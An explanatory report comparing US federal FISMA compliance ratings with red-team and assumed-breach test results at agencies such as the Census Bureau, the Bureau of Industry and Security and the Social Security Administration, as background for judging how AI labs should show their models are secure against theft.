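# Federal cybersecurity ratings, red-team results and the choice of security tests for AI labs

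## What do compliance ratings and red-team tests each measure?

Independent evaluators review the cybersecurity of US federal agencies every year, but in a test reported in 2022, simulated attackers took control of critical systems at the Census Bureau.

A compliance rating is the result of a review in which an evaluator compares an organization's safeguards with those that law and policy require. It can be a score, a maturity level, or permission to run a system. A red-team test measures how far people get when they are authorized to try to break into the organization. Federal agencies have undergone both for more than twenty years, so their record is useful to regulators who now have to decide how AI companies should show that their models are secure against theft.

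### FISMA and the people who carry it out

The ratings come from the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which Congress rewrote in 2014 as the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Both versions are called FISMA.

The head of each agency has the main duty to protect its systems. *Public Printing and Documents*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains FISMA, requires that person to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a break-in could cause. A page of public weather data therefore needs less protection than a database of tax returns. The agency head delegates the authority to enforce the rules to the chief information officer, who appoints a senior security officer and maintains a security program for the whole agency. As part of that program, the agency must test the safeguards of every system in its inventory at least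 once a year.

The agency does all of this checking itself. Its inspector general (IG), who works inside the agency but independently of its management, also evaluates the program each year or selects an outside auditor to do so. The U.S. Code only requires the evaluator to test "a representative subset" of the agency's systems, so the judgment of the whole program is based partly on a sample.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that manages the federal budget, sets security policy for federal agencies and reports to Congress on the results. The Department of Homeland Security administers the policy day to day, mostly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The department can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and since 2021 the U.S. Code has also allowed it to hunt for weaknesses in their networks "with or without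 advance notice". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes the technical standards.

Military and intelligence systems fall under partly separate rules. The law classes equipment that is integral to a weapon as a "national security system", and Homeland Security's powers do not cover such systems. They still undergo the yearly evaluation, but the agency head chooses who evaluates them, and OMB receives only a summary. Outsiders therefore know much less about how weapon systems score than about how a civilian agency such as the Department of Education scores.

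### Security controls and permission to operate

These checks are organized around security controls, which are required safeguards. Agencies usually take their controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, which NIST last noted as updated in August 2025. One control, "least privilege," reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, limits people and programs to the access they need for their assigned tasks. For example, an accountant might be able to open the payroll files but not install software on other people's computers. An attacker who steals her password gets the payroll files but should get little else.

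Many entries in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contain blanks for the organization to fill in. The entry on penetration testing, for example, calls for such tests but lets the organization decide how often to run them and on which systems. An organization satisfies this control by running the test, whether or not the testers get in. Other controls cover fixing the weaknesses found.

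Before a system goes into use, a senior official, who must be a federal employee, has to accept the risk of running it and is accountable for that risk. This formal permission is called the authorization to operate. As NIST describes the process, the official bases the decision on a package containing the system's security plan, a report on the assessment of its controls, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and dates for repairing them. A system can therefore hold a valid authorization while everyone involved knows it has weaknesses. The official has judged that the remaining risk is worth taking, which does not require judging that an attacker would fail.

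Older reports call the earlier version of this process "certification and accreditation". Certification was the technical assessment of a system's controls, and accreditation was an official's decision to accept the remaining risk. Agencies typically repeated both every three years. In 2010 NIST began replacing this process with the Risk Management Framework, under which agencies are supposed to monitor their controls continuously and officials renew authorizations based on new evidence. The decision itself changed little, so a reader can infer roughly the same thing from a 2006 accreditation as from a 2026 authorization, namely that someone examined the controls and a senior official signed off.

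### What Congress changed in 2014

The 2002 evaluation clause of FISMA, which survives in the U.S. Code's *Annual independent evaluation*, gave the purpose of the yearly review as "to determine the effectiveness" of the agency's program and required tests on a representative subset of systems. But the assessment that IGs then had to write, according to the U.S. Code (2008), was one "of compliance" with the law and with related policies and standards. The 2014 rewrite kept the purpose and the tests but changed the assessment to one of effectiveness. The usual summary, that FISMA was about compliance until 2014 and about effectiveness afterwards, is therefore true only of the required assessment.

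Practice was slower to change. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), published by CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, explains that the council's questionnaires for IGs had consisted largely of yes/no questions, such as whether the agency had provided security awareness training to its staff. A "yes" showed that the training had taken place, but not whether anyone who took it could now recognize a malicious email. CIGIE concedes that such questions made it hard to judge effectiveness consistently.

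Starting in 2015, the council replaced the questions with a maturity model, a five-level scale from "ad hoc" to "optimized". The model covered one area of security in the first year and all of them by 2017. OMB considers level 4, "managed and measurable", to be effective, though an IG may reach a different conclusion if they give reasons. Because the method changed, a good score from 2008 isn't directly comparable to an "effective" rating from 2020.

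*Federal Information Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that OMB had no plan for checking whether the new scale measured the same thing at every agency. OMB and its partners later produced a guide that suggests what evidence an IG should look at for each level, and GAO closed its recommendation. A common guide should make ratings more comparable, but it doesn't show how closely two IGs would agree about the same agency.

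CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which OMB and CIGIE told IGs to use again for fiscal 2026, uses NIST's definition of "effective". Under that definition, a control is effective if it is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome "with respect to meeting the security requirements". The control is judged against a set of requirements, with no reference to a particular attacker. Level 4 is similar, because an agency reaches it by measuring how well its policies work and using the results to make changes. This is a good habit and probably makes break-ins harder, but it describes how an agency manages its security.

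The same CISA document does urge IGs to weigh the practical impact of weak controls and to look beyond "the mere presence or absence of controls". It also lists penetration tests among the evidence they should consider. The ratings have moved toward outcomes over time, but they are still not attack tests.

A recent audit of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises the large US mortgage companies, includes both the older and newer verdicts. FHFA's inspector general hired the accounting firm Sikich to evaluate the agency's security for the year to March 2026. According to FHFA OIG's *Audit of the Federal Housing Finance Agency’s Information Security Programs and Practices* (2026), Sikich concluded that the agency had complied with FISMA but that its security program was not effective, at level 2 overall. Security training, the subject of the old yes/no question, earned the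 top level.

### Four kinds of test

People use "red team" loosely for almost any security test, and the differences between these tests matter a lot when someone reports that an agency "failed" one.

| Test | What the testers start with | Do the defenders know? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software that checks machines for known flaws | Usually; they often run it themselves | A list of flaws, with no break-in |
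| Penetration test | A defined set of systems, often with detailed knowledge of them | Often | Exploiting a weakness, which proves that it is real |
| Red-team exercise | A goal, and whatever a real adversary could discover or trick staff into revealing | Usually only a few officials do | Reaching the goal, preferably without anyone noticing |
| Assumed-breach test | A foothold inside the network, such as an ordinary employee's account | It varies | Getting from the foothold to something valuable |

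An automated scan is cheap and can cover thousands of machines, but it cannot establish whether an attacker could combine three minor flaws into a serious one. That takes a person, so NIST describes penetration testing as work for teams with demonstrable skills that "goes beyond automated vulnerability scanning". In the standard method, testers study the system with full knowledge of it, identify likely weaknesses, and then try to exploit them. All parties agree on the rules beforehand. NIST notes that the result depends on the limits on the testers' time, resources and skills.

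A red team tests the whole organization, including its people. Its members may send deceptive emails, phone the help desk or look over somebody's shoulder, as well as attack software. The exercise also tests whether the defenders detect the intruders and respond well. Advance warning can distort the result, because a security team that knows when an attack is coming will watch more closely at that time. NIST's glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* adds that the defenders (the "blue team") typically face the attacks over a significant period and in a realistic setting.

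An assumed-breach test starts with the testers already having access to the network. Its designers reason that a patient adversary will eventually trick an employee into revealing a password, so they give the testers that password and spend the available time on the inner defenses. The testers often try to take over the account of a domain administrator, which controls most of the computers and users on a Windows network. Success is evidence of what could happen after a break-in, but it doesn't show that the testers could have broken in from outside. News reports of these tests sometimes omit this distinction. The categories also overlap, since a red team may start with access to the network too.

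None of the four was originally a pass-or-fail test. NIST's glossary entry *red team* gives the objective as improving an organization's security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A team that finds nothing may have faced excellent defenses, or it may have had only two weeks and a narrow set of rules. An IG's rating, however, is designed as a grade. Regulators who want to use attack tests as grades have to decide things that testers could leave open, such as how good the attackers must be and how long they get.

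Federal rules do not require red-team exercises for every system. NIST sets baselines of security controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, where impact means the harm a failure would cause. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a browsable copy of NIST's control catalogue, includes independent penetration testing in the high-impact baseline but lists red-team exercises as an optional addition. An agency can therefore implement every control in the strictest standard baseline without ever undergoing a red-team exercise.

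### Two questions, and a strict definition of the gap

A compliance rating measures whether the required safeguards are in place, while a red-team test measures whether a particular attacker can reach a particular goal unnoticed. The rating covers many areas, from staff training to backup plans, most of which a given attacker will never touch. The test covers only the path the attackers happen to find. An organization can therefore do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong. The two also differ in scope, since a FISMA rating describes the program of a whole agency or department, an authorization describes one system, and an intruder may cross several systems within hours.

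This makes it easy to find a contradiction where there is none. A rating and a test result conflict only if an organization held an acceptable rating and an attack test against it succeeded at about the same time. An acceptable rating means an effective program under the current model, a good score under the earlier one, or a valid authorization if the test concerned a single system. An agency that was compliant but not effective, like FHFA in 2026, did not pass. The rating and the test must also cover the same organization, because a department's rating may be weak evidence about one bureau inside it. They must be close in time because a rating from three years before the test describes a network that has since changed.

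The definition excludes many of the most dramatic cases. If an IG had already rated an agency's program as poor and a red team then easily broke in, the two measures agreed. Such cases should be common. CIGIE found that about 60 percent of agencies ran effective programs between 2020 and 2023, so a red team that picked its targets at random would pick a poorly rated agency about two times in five.

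The two measures are not fully independent, because IGs sometimes carry out attack tests themselves and count the results in their ratings. According to FHFA OIG, Sikich's rating of FHFA took into account an internal penetration test that the IG's office was still running, along with earlier audits of the agency's defenses. The inspector general of the National Archives also included penetration testing in a FISMA audit and issued a separate alert about it, NARA OIG's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified During the Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 FISMA Audit*. If a successful attack lowers an agency's rating, the agency drops out of the count of gaps between ratings and test results, even if its controls had looked fine on paper before the test. Agreement between a low rating and a successful attack is therefore weaker evidence for checklists than it seems, unless the evaluator reached the rating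 without knowing the attack's result.

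## How does a program earn an acceptable rating?

An IG starts rating a federal security program by answering 25 questions, which the official guidance calls metrics. Each is about how far the agency has got with a particular practice, such as keeping an accurate list of its computers. CISA's document for fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, contains 20 core metrics, which IGs score every year, and 5 supplemental ones, which were new that year. The metrics fall into ten domains, such as security training, and the domains fall into six functions from a NIST framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. "Govern" covers strategy, responsibilities and suppliers, and "identify" covers knowing what the agency owns and what could happen to it.

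### From 25 questions to one verdict

For every metric, the guidance describes what an agency does at each of the five maturity levels. The first metric concerns cybersecurity profiles, documents that compare the security an agency has now with the security it wants.

| Level | General meaning | An agency's cybersecurity profiles at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ad hoc | Staff react to problems without formal policies | The agency has no formal process for writing profiles |
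| 2, defined | Policies exist on paper, but staff don't apply them consistently | The agency has written down how it will make profiles and what they will cover |
| 3, consistently implemented | Staff apply the policies, but the agency lacks good measures of how well they work | The agency keeps profiles up to date and has a plan for closing the gaps |
| 4, managed and measurable | The agency measures how well its policies work and changes them accordingly | The agency tracks its progress toward the target with measurable objectives |
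| 5, optimized | Good practice is routine, and the agency adapts it as threats change | The agency follows its progress in near real time and adjusts the target using intelligence about threats |

Accounting firms do much of the scoring. For its report *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), the Treasury's Office of Inspector General hired the firm RMA Associates to evaluate the council, a tiny agency that Congress created after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. RMA interviewed officials, read policies and service agreements, tested controls, and marked each level of each metric "met" or "not met".

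The evaluator then averages the core metrics within each domain and function, and averages the functions to get a figure for the whole program. The supplemental metrics get a separate average. In CISA's example, two functions are at level 3 and three are at level 4, so the program's average is (3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.6. (The example has only five functions, probably because it is older than "govern", which OMB and CIGIE added in 2025.)

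CISA's sample scores for the identify function are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.6. That doesn't automatically become a 4, because OMB dropped automatic rounding to give IGs more flexibility. The IG decides what level a 3.6 amounts to. Before fiscal 2023, IGs used the most common level instead of the average, so the same scores would have earned a 4, the passing level. Averaging has a drawback too, since several high scores can hide a very low one.

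Attack tests are considered only at the end, and they aren't scored. CISA groups penetration tests with vulnerability scans, progress on the IG's earlier recommendations, and recent security incidents as "other data points" to consider alongside the averages. The guidance doesn't set how much weight a successful break-in should carry. The instructions would allow one IG to fail a program because of a break-in and another to treat it as a local problem in a program that averages 4.1.

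The IG's judgment matters more than the decimal scores make it seem. In CISA's example, a fictional agency passes on "identify" with a 3.6, fails on "recover" with a 3.4, and fails overall with a 3.3. IGs must explain the overall rating and comment on every metric they score below level 4.

RMA used this freedom with the Gulf Coast council. The council's core metrics averaged 3.82, and three of its six functions were at level 3, but Treasury OIG reported that RMA had found all six functions and the whole program effective. The council has no servers, only laptops that connect through a leased wireless access point. It handles no personal data itself, and outside providers run its other systems. RMA found no exceptions in its tests. The evaluators acknowledged that they couldn't measure how well the council handled security incidents because it had had none, and they noted that one person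 oversaw all of its IT.

This seems like a reasonable verdict on a very small target, but other auditors apply a stricter rule. Brown & Company's *Independent Audit of the Council of the Inspectors General* (2026) states that a program must be rated at level 4 to count as effective. CIGIE, the council being audited, reached level 4, so the stricter rule didn't affect its result. But OMB and CIGIE's own guidance is looser, so two programs rated "effective" may have met different standards.

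### A formula that favors governance and inventories

In fiscal 2025, OMB and CIGIE also tried out another way of combining the scores. CyberScope, the software through which IGs submit their results, did the calculation in the background. The pilot picks out eight "foundational" metrics and gives them double weight:

((foundational metrics × 2) + (remaining core metrics × 1)) / 3

An agency that averages 2.5 on the foundational metrics and 4.0 on the remaining core metrics gets ((2.5 × 2) + (4.0 × 1)) / 3 = 3.0.

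Three of the eight foundational metrics cover governance: the profiles described above, a strategy for managing risk, and a clear division of responsibilities. Four cover inventories of systems, hardware, software and data. The last covers business impact analyses, which are studies of what an agency would lose if a system went down.

The foundational metrics carry more weight than the "× 2" suggests because the two groups differ in size. Four of the eight foundational metrics are core metrics, which leaves 16 core metrics in the other group. If the formula uses a plain average for each group, the eight foundational metrics determine two-thirds of the score and the other 16 determine one-third. Each foundational metric then counts four times as much as a metric in the other group, such as one about who can log in to what. The formula omits the fifth supplemental metric, which is about monitoring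 the security of the agency's own devices.

CISA gives the foundational metrics extra weight because other work depends on the practices they measure. This is sensible, since an agency can't monitor or repair a server it doesn't know it has. But we should also look at how the formula treats two imaginary agencies, each with even scores within each group of metrics. The first is the one above, which scores 2.5 on the foundational metrics and 4.0 on the rest. The second scores 4.0 on the foundational metrics and 2.5 on the rest, so it has excellent inventories and governance but weak access controls and monitoring.

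| | Plain average of the 20 core metrics | Weighted pilot score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak foundations (2.5), strong remaining controls (4.0) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Strong foundations (4.0), weak remaining controls (2.5) | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The weighting moves the second agency ahead of the first, although the second is weak in the group that contains most of the controls an intruder would run into. The pilot score may well be a better guide to whether an agency can improve its security over several years, but it is probably a worse guide than the plain average to what a red team would achieve next month.

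### Most agencies pass, but most large ones fail

CIGIE's 60 percent pass rate covers 84 to 86 agencies a year, and it stayed about the same when IGs switched in 2023 from basing ratings on the most common level to using averages. But GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) called the government's implementation of FISMA "mostly ineffective". IGs had rated 15 of 23 large civilian agencies as not effective in fiscal 2022. The previous year's figure was 18 of 23, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*.

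Both counts can be right, because they cover different agencies. CIGIE's total includes 24 large agencies and about 60 small ones. GAO looked only at the large ones and left out the Department of Defense because it classifies its results.

Sixty percent of the 84 agencies in 2022 is about 50. Only 8 of the large civilian agencies passed, so about 42 of the 60 small agencies must have passed, or roughly 70 percent. This estimate is rough because Defense could change the count by one and CIGIE's 60 percent is a rounded figure for several years, but neither would eliminate the difference in pass rates between large and small agencies.

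The government-wide pass rate therefore mostly reflects small agencies, because CIGIE's percentage counts a tiny office as much as the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2022, about two-thirds of large civilian agencies had failing ratings, compared with about two-fifths of all agencies.

Small agencies might pass more often because their systems are simpler, or because IGs rate them more leniently. CIGIE explicitly allows leniency, for example when the IG of a small agency with a narrow mission and a modest budget decides that a higher level would cost more than it was worth. It isn't possible to tell from the pass rates alone which explanation is right, and the Gulf Coast evaluation contains some evidence of both.

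Agency officials and IGs who use the metrics told GAO that some don't always evaluate a security program accurately, and that the metrics should take more account of risk, staffing and agency size. GAO recommended that OMB improve the metrics, and OMB neither agreed nor disagreed.

CIGIE's count stops at fiscal 2023. Later audits of individual agencies show mixed results, but they can't replace a government-wide figure because they aren't a random sample. The Department of Health and Human Services failed in fiscal 2025 for the sixth year in a row, according to Ernst & Young's *The Department of Health and Human Services’ FY 2025 Federal Information Security* (2026). The Small Business Administration fell short in nine of ten domains but earned the top level for incident response, according to SBA OIG's *Report 26-10* (2026).

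The Internal Revenue Service failed in fiscal 2026. It passed on govern, respond and recover but fell short on identify, protect and detect, Bracken (2026) reported in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*. Six of the seven systems auditors sampled had critical vulnerabilities that staff had not repaired within the required 30 days. A plain average gives every function equal weight, but an attacker meets the defenses under "protect" and "detect" first.

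A program can earn an acceptable rating despite a fair number of known problems, just as a system can receive an authorization to operate with them. Department of Education OIG (2025) found the department's program effective, with nine of ten domains at level 4, but also listed sixteen shortcomings, which auditors call conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency earned an overall level 4 for the same year with 19 of its 25 metrics at that level, according to EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026).

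### Why the Federal Reserve Board fell two levels

The cybersecurity program of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System, which runs the US central bank, was rated level 4 in fiscal 2024, level 3 in 2025 and level 2 in 2026. The scale changed over that period, so the lower ratings don't by themselves show that security collapsed.

Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the Board's Information Security Program* (2025) reports that the number of metrics had fallen from 37 to 25 and that "govern" was a new function. One of the new metrics covered cybersecurity profiles, and the Board's lack of them was among its weaknesses that year. The Board presumably had no profiles in 2024 either, but inspectors general weren't yet scoring them.

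The IG also found real problems. Eleven of the Board's 13 divisions had their own IT groups, and the chief information officer had limited insight into those groups' staff and spending. Only 48 of the 88 full-time cybersecurity employees reported to that officer. The Board had left 18 of the IG's 23 earlier recommendations open, including important ones about insider threats and preventing data loss. Its rating fell even though it had improved its register of security risks and written a new monitoring strategy during the year.

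In 2026 the IG gave several reasons for the fall to level 2, including the Board's scattered IT operations, inconsistent enforcement of its policies, and open recommendations. *Fed watchdog pushes central bank toward more streamlined IT operations* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the IG also blamed an updated scoring method that "makes higher ratings more difficult to achieve". The IG considers the new method more accurate.

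It is unclear what this update was. The questions were the same as in 2025 because OMB and CIGIE had told IGs to reuse them. Treasury OIG dates that instruction to March 17, 2026. RMA was still using plain averages that August.

The update may have been the weighted formula. According to CISA's 2025 document, OMB and CIGIE planned to use lessons from the pilot in fiscal 2026, and CyberScope would show IGs the weighted results. Heavier weights on governance would lower the score of an agency like the Board, whose main weakness is governance. But RMA used plain averages, which suggests that not every evaluator switched to the formula. The IG may instead have meant the 2025 changes, which would still explain part of the fall from level 4 in 2024. Bracken doesn't specify what the update was, so neither explanation is established.

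The fall in the Board's rating doesn't measure how much easier the Board's systems became to break into. Someone would have to rescore the 2026 program under the 2024 rules to separate the change in method from the change in security. A regulator that adopts a maturity scale can expect the same problem whenever the scale improves, unless evaluators score at least one year under both the old and new rules.

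The same IG's office also evaluates the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which fell from level 4 to level 2 in fiscal 2025 for mostly operational reasons. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, reported that the bureau was no longer keeping up with its authorizations to operate many systems, and that its officials were accepting risks in memos without a documented analysis.

The bureau was still at level 2 in 2026, after losing nearly 30 percent of its staff in two years. Its chief information officer, Christopher Chilbert, objected that the audit left out important work. According to *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says* (Bracken, 2026), he wrote that the bureau had cut its vulnerabilities by 55 percent and retired 46 systems, and that none of this affected its FISMA score. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a 55 percent cut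 could leave the most dangerous flaws in place. But removing 46 systems gives attackers fewer places to start. If Chilbert is right about the scoring, an agency can become harder to break into without improving its rating.

### Letter grades and risk scores

Earlier ratings had similar problems. In the 2000s, the House of Representatives' government reform committee turned agencies' yearly FISMA reports into letter grades, and the government as a whole got a D-plus for 2005. The grades attracted attention, but they depended on what agencies and IGs reported, which in those years was mainly about compliance.

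The later House FITARA scorecard, named after a 2014 law on federal IT, grades agencies on modernizing their technology, with cybersecurity as one component. In one edition, the number of agencies with a B fell from ten to seven, and only one agency kept its A. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Data Gaps Lower FITARA Scores* attributes the unusually low grades partly to changes in the categories and partly to missing cybersecurity data. An agency's grade could therefore drop even if its defenses had not changed.

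Around 2010 the State Department's chief information security officer, John Streufert, told Congress that certification and accreditation had cost the department a great deal of money and produced shelves of documents that soon went out of date. By then the department had started scanning its computers every few days. It gave each computer points for weaknesses such as missing software updates and graded local managers on the totals, so they could see within days whether a repair had helped.

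Under this kind of score, Chilbert would have received credit for his 55 percent. It reflects the condition of the machines much more closely than a maturity level does, and it is much harder to satisfy with documents. But it is still a vulnerability scan, so it can only count the flaws the software is programmed to detect, on the computers it can reach.

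## Which civilian agencies passed on paper and were then penetrated?

None of the best-documented civilian cases is a clear-cut example of an agency being penetrated at about the time it held an acceptable rating. The Social Security Administration comes closest. It had one of the better FISMA scores among large agencies in the year that testers took over its network, but its auditors also reported a serious deficiency that year. In most of the other cases, the IG had already rated the department's security as poor, so the test result was consistent with the rating.

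The table pairs each test with the latest known verdict from around the same time and notes what that verdict covered.

| Organization tested | Verdict on paper, and its level | Date of test | Type of test | Result | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | Score of 84, sixth of 24 large agencies, but with a "significant deficiency" (whole agency, fiscal 2015) | August 2015 | Assumed breach | Testers took control and copied personal data | Good on organization and date; the verdict itself is mixed |
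| Census Bureau | Level 2, not effective (Commerce Department, fiscal 2021) | August 2021 to March 2022 | Red team, then assumed breach | Undetected takeover of a domain administrator account | Good on date, weak on organization; agreement |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | Level 2, not effective (Transportation Department, fiscal 2021) | Reported October 2021 | Penetration test | Testers got in through web servers and reached 13.6 million records | Fair on date, weak on organization; agreement |
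| Department of Education | Significant weaknesses in four of five areas (whole department, 2015) | 2015 | Penetration test | Undetected takeover of the main network | Good, but the test was part of the rating; agreement |
| Transportation Department's central network | Unfavorable FISMA report (whole department, 2013) | Reported September 2013 | Penetration tests and scans | Network exposed to compromise | Fair; agreement |
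| Bureau of Industry and Security | No rating of its own; a security plan wrongly listed one safeguard as supplied by the department (one network, 2022) | Between May 2024 and April 2025 | Assumed breach | Testers moved across three networks and removed over 100,000 fictitious records | Concerns one control, so not counted |

### The Census Bureau takeover

The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, suffered a real attack before its red-team test. On January 11, 2020, an unknown attacker began exploiting a flaw in the servers that gave the bureau's staff remote access to its networks. Commerce OIG's *The U.S. Census Bureau's Mishandling of a January 2020 Cybersecurity Incident* (2021) explains that the vendor had published the flaw and steps to protect against it more than three weeks earlier. A member of the bureau's incident response team had attended two meetings where CISA discussed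 the flaw, but the team didn't coordinate with the people who had to carry out those steps until after the attack. The bureau had also left the servers off its list of machines to scan for known flaws.

The attacker created new user accounts on the servers. The bureau's firewalls then blocked attempts to set up a backdoor, a hidden way back into a system. But the bureau took more than two weeks to realize that the servers had been compromised, because its software for collecting security logs wasn't set up to send alerts. During the audit, the bureau gave the IG evidence that it had since added automatic alerts.

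The IG then hired a red team to test how the bureau would handle a more advanced attacker. The team worked from August 2021 to March 2022 and had six goals. It first tried to break in from outside the network, but the bureau's perimeter defenses stopped it. The bureau then gave the team a foothold inside, and the exercise continued as an assumed-breach test.

From that foothold the team took over a domain administrator account, and nobody at the bureau noticed. According to The Record's *Census Bureau disputes Inspector General claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*, which is based on the IG's redacted report, the team then found a shared folder of employees' hiring forms, which included names, home addresses and Social Security numbers. Twice over two weeks, the details of about ten people appeared in the folder and then disappeared. The team opened the files and simulated sending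 them out of the network. It also used insecure programs to send fake emails from a census.gov address. The IG counted 11 security weaknesses in all.

The bureau's systems logged activity by the red team without raising an alert, even though the bureau had recently shown the IG that its logging software could send alerts automatically. The new alerts may have worked well against the kind of traffic the bureau saw in 2020, but the red team got past them. A reviewer who asked only whether the bureau had automatic alerts would probably have given it credit for them.

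The bureau disputed the IG's account. A spokesperson told The Record that the testers "failed to gain access to our system or information via their own efforts" and that the bureau had vetted them and granted them special access. This is compatible with the IG's report that the outer defenses held against this team for as long as it tried them, but the inner defenses failed. The IG's broader conclusion, that the bureau wasn't effectively protected against a simulated real-world attack, depends on the assumption that a real attacker would eventually get inside.

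The 2020 attack makes that assumption reasonable, since an outsider had already used a publicly available exploit to create accounts on the bureau's servers. A later report, Commerce OIG's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025), argues more generally that attackers who get into a network often use trusted access to bypass traditional security measures, so defenses inside the network matter as much as those around it. The bureau objected mainly to how the IG described the exercise, and it agreed with all of the findings and recommendations.

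The Commerce Department hadn't passed on paper either. The White House's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* lists it at level 2 overall for fiscal 2021, with level 3 for "identify" and "respond" and level 2 for "protect", "detect" and "recover". Commerce OIG's *Fiscal Year 2022 FISMA Compliance Audit* (2022) says the IG opened the next yearly audit on March 25, 2022, so the 2021 rating was still the latest when the test ended.

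FCW's *IG report points to weaknesses in the Commerce Department's infosec program* (2022) reports that the department's security program had not matured in more than five years and that its system security plans were frequently inaccurate. According to the news site MeriTalk, the inspector general also found that the department did not consistently carry out reliable assessments of its systems. Authorizations depend on those plans and assessments, so a valid authorization at Commerce was weaker evidence of security than it should have been.

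The test results also match the rating in some details, because the red team succeeded through weaknesses in protection and detection, where the department had scored only level 2. But the IG based the rating on 15 systems from across the department and its bureaus, and the Census Bureau could have been better or worse than their average. The comparison would be much closer if we could use the authorizations of the systems that the team took over instead of the department's rating.

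Commerce would also appear to have passed on paper if we used a different rating. The White House's yearly report gives each agency a "CIO rating" next to the IG's, along with a self-assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Commerce's overall CIO rating for 2021 was "Managing Risk", which Homeland Security's own entry describes as the maximum. The reverse happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the IG rated effective at level 4 but whose CIO rating was only "At Risk". Whether an agency "passed" can therefore depend on who rated it. The IG's rating is better here because it comes from outside the agency's management.

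### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Commerce IG later ran a similar test at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology. BIS has good reason to expect sophisticated attackers. In July 2023, hackers based in China broke into Commerce Department email accounts, including the Secretary's and some at BIS.

The IG's staff attacked three BIS networks, which they call A, B and C. They started from the inside, acting as an intruder who had already broken in or as a disloyal employee. On Network A, BIS detected none of their activity, even when they tried to set off its security tools. On Networks B and C, it detected nothing for about nine days, until the testers did something they expected to trigger an alert. BIS staff responded to the alert.

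The staff's response didn't get rid of the testers. Staff once disabled the account the testers were using but left a linked administrator account open. They also blocked one of the testers' internet addresses on Network B but forgot to block it on the other two networks. After staff locked the testers out of their accounts, the testers phoned the BIS help desk, which gave them the password to a local administrator account without checking who they were. Many BIS devices shared that password, so the testers could use it to move between them.

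The testers also sent more than 100,000 fictitious records containing Social Security and passport numbers out of the three networks. BIS only discovered this four days later, while reviewing the incident. Network B was supposed to be the best protected because it contained the most sensitive data, but the testers got around its misconfigured restrictions on outside connections.

Passwords were another weakness. BIS employees log in with smart cards or security tokens, which the IG considers a strong safeguard. But BIS had left the employees' original passwords working, and the testers guessed those of 847 of 6,638 accounts. Of those accounts, 814 still had the default password that the help desk assigned to every new account. An evaluator could have truthfully recorded that BIS had adopted strong authentication, even though the testers showed that an attacker didn't need to defeat it.

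In this case, paper and practice directly contradicted each other on one control, protection against malicious software. The security plan for Network A required this protection, which the department provides through endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual computers and servers for suspicious activity. When BIS managers last verified the control in 2022, the plan listed it as inherited, meaning the department provided it on the bureau's behalf. The list of shared controls, however, marked it as out of scope. The testers found no EDR on any Network A machine they examined.

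This is a good example of a required safeguard that exists only in a document, but it concerns a single control. The Commerce IG rates the whole department, so BIS has no passing grade of its own that the test could contradict.

On networks B and C, the bureau did have an EDR tool that it could have used for threat hunting, which means searching for intruders who have not set off an alert. The department's security standard listed threat hunting as optional, and BIS chose not to do it. BIS broke several other rules, but it could have followed the standard on this point and still missed the testers for nine days. It accepted all 13 of the IG's recommendations, including one to start threat hunting.

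Commerce OIG's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program Increase the Risk* reports similar problems at the department's headquarters. The Office of the Secretary had not properly configured its security tools to detect incidents, and its staff mishandled a simulated one. Testers found weak detection or response in three separate parts of Commerce, so the low score for "detect" in 2021 probably reflected a real weakness across the department, even though the test of BIS came several years later.

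### The Social Security Administration's good score

The Social Security Administration (SSA) stores sensitive information about nearly every American, living or dead. In August 2015 the Department of Homeland Security tested the SSA's defenses at the SSA's request. The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *Social Security Administration* (2017), the transcript of a hearing held in May 2016.

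Carolyn Colvin, who was running the agency at the time, told the committee that SSA had let the testers in, so this was an assumed-breach test. According to Representative Will Hurd, the testers then raised their privileges and took control of the entire system. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said they had seen and copied personal data and had sent personal data out of the network. An earlier question of his referred to something "randomly generated", so the material they sent out may have been invented for the test.

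SSA did well on paper. In *Statement for the Record*, Marti Eckert (2016), the agency's chief information security officer, gave its FISMA score for fiscal 2015 as 84, the sixth best of 24 large agencies. Chaffetz noted that SSA had scored at least 96 percent in three of the previous four years. Eckert also testified that the agency met all nine of the government's cross-agency cybersecurity goals and was one of ten large agencies with no critical vulnerabilities on a Homeland Security scorecard.

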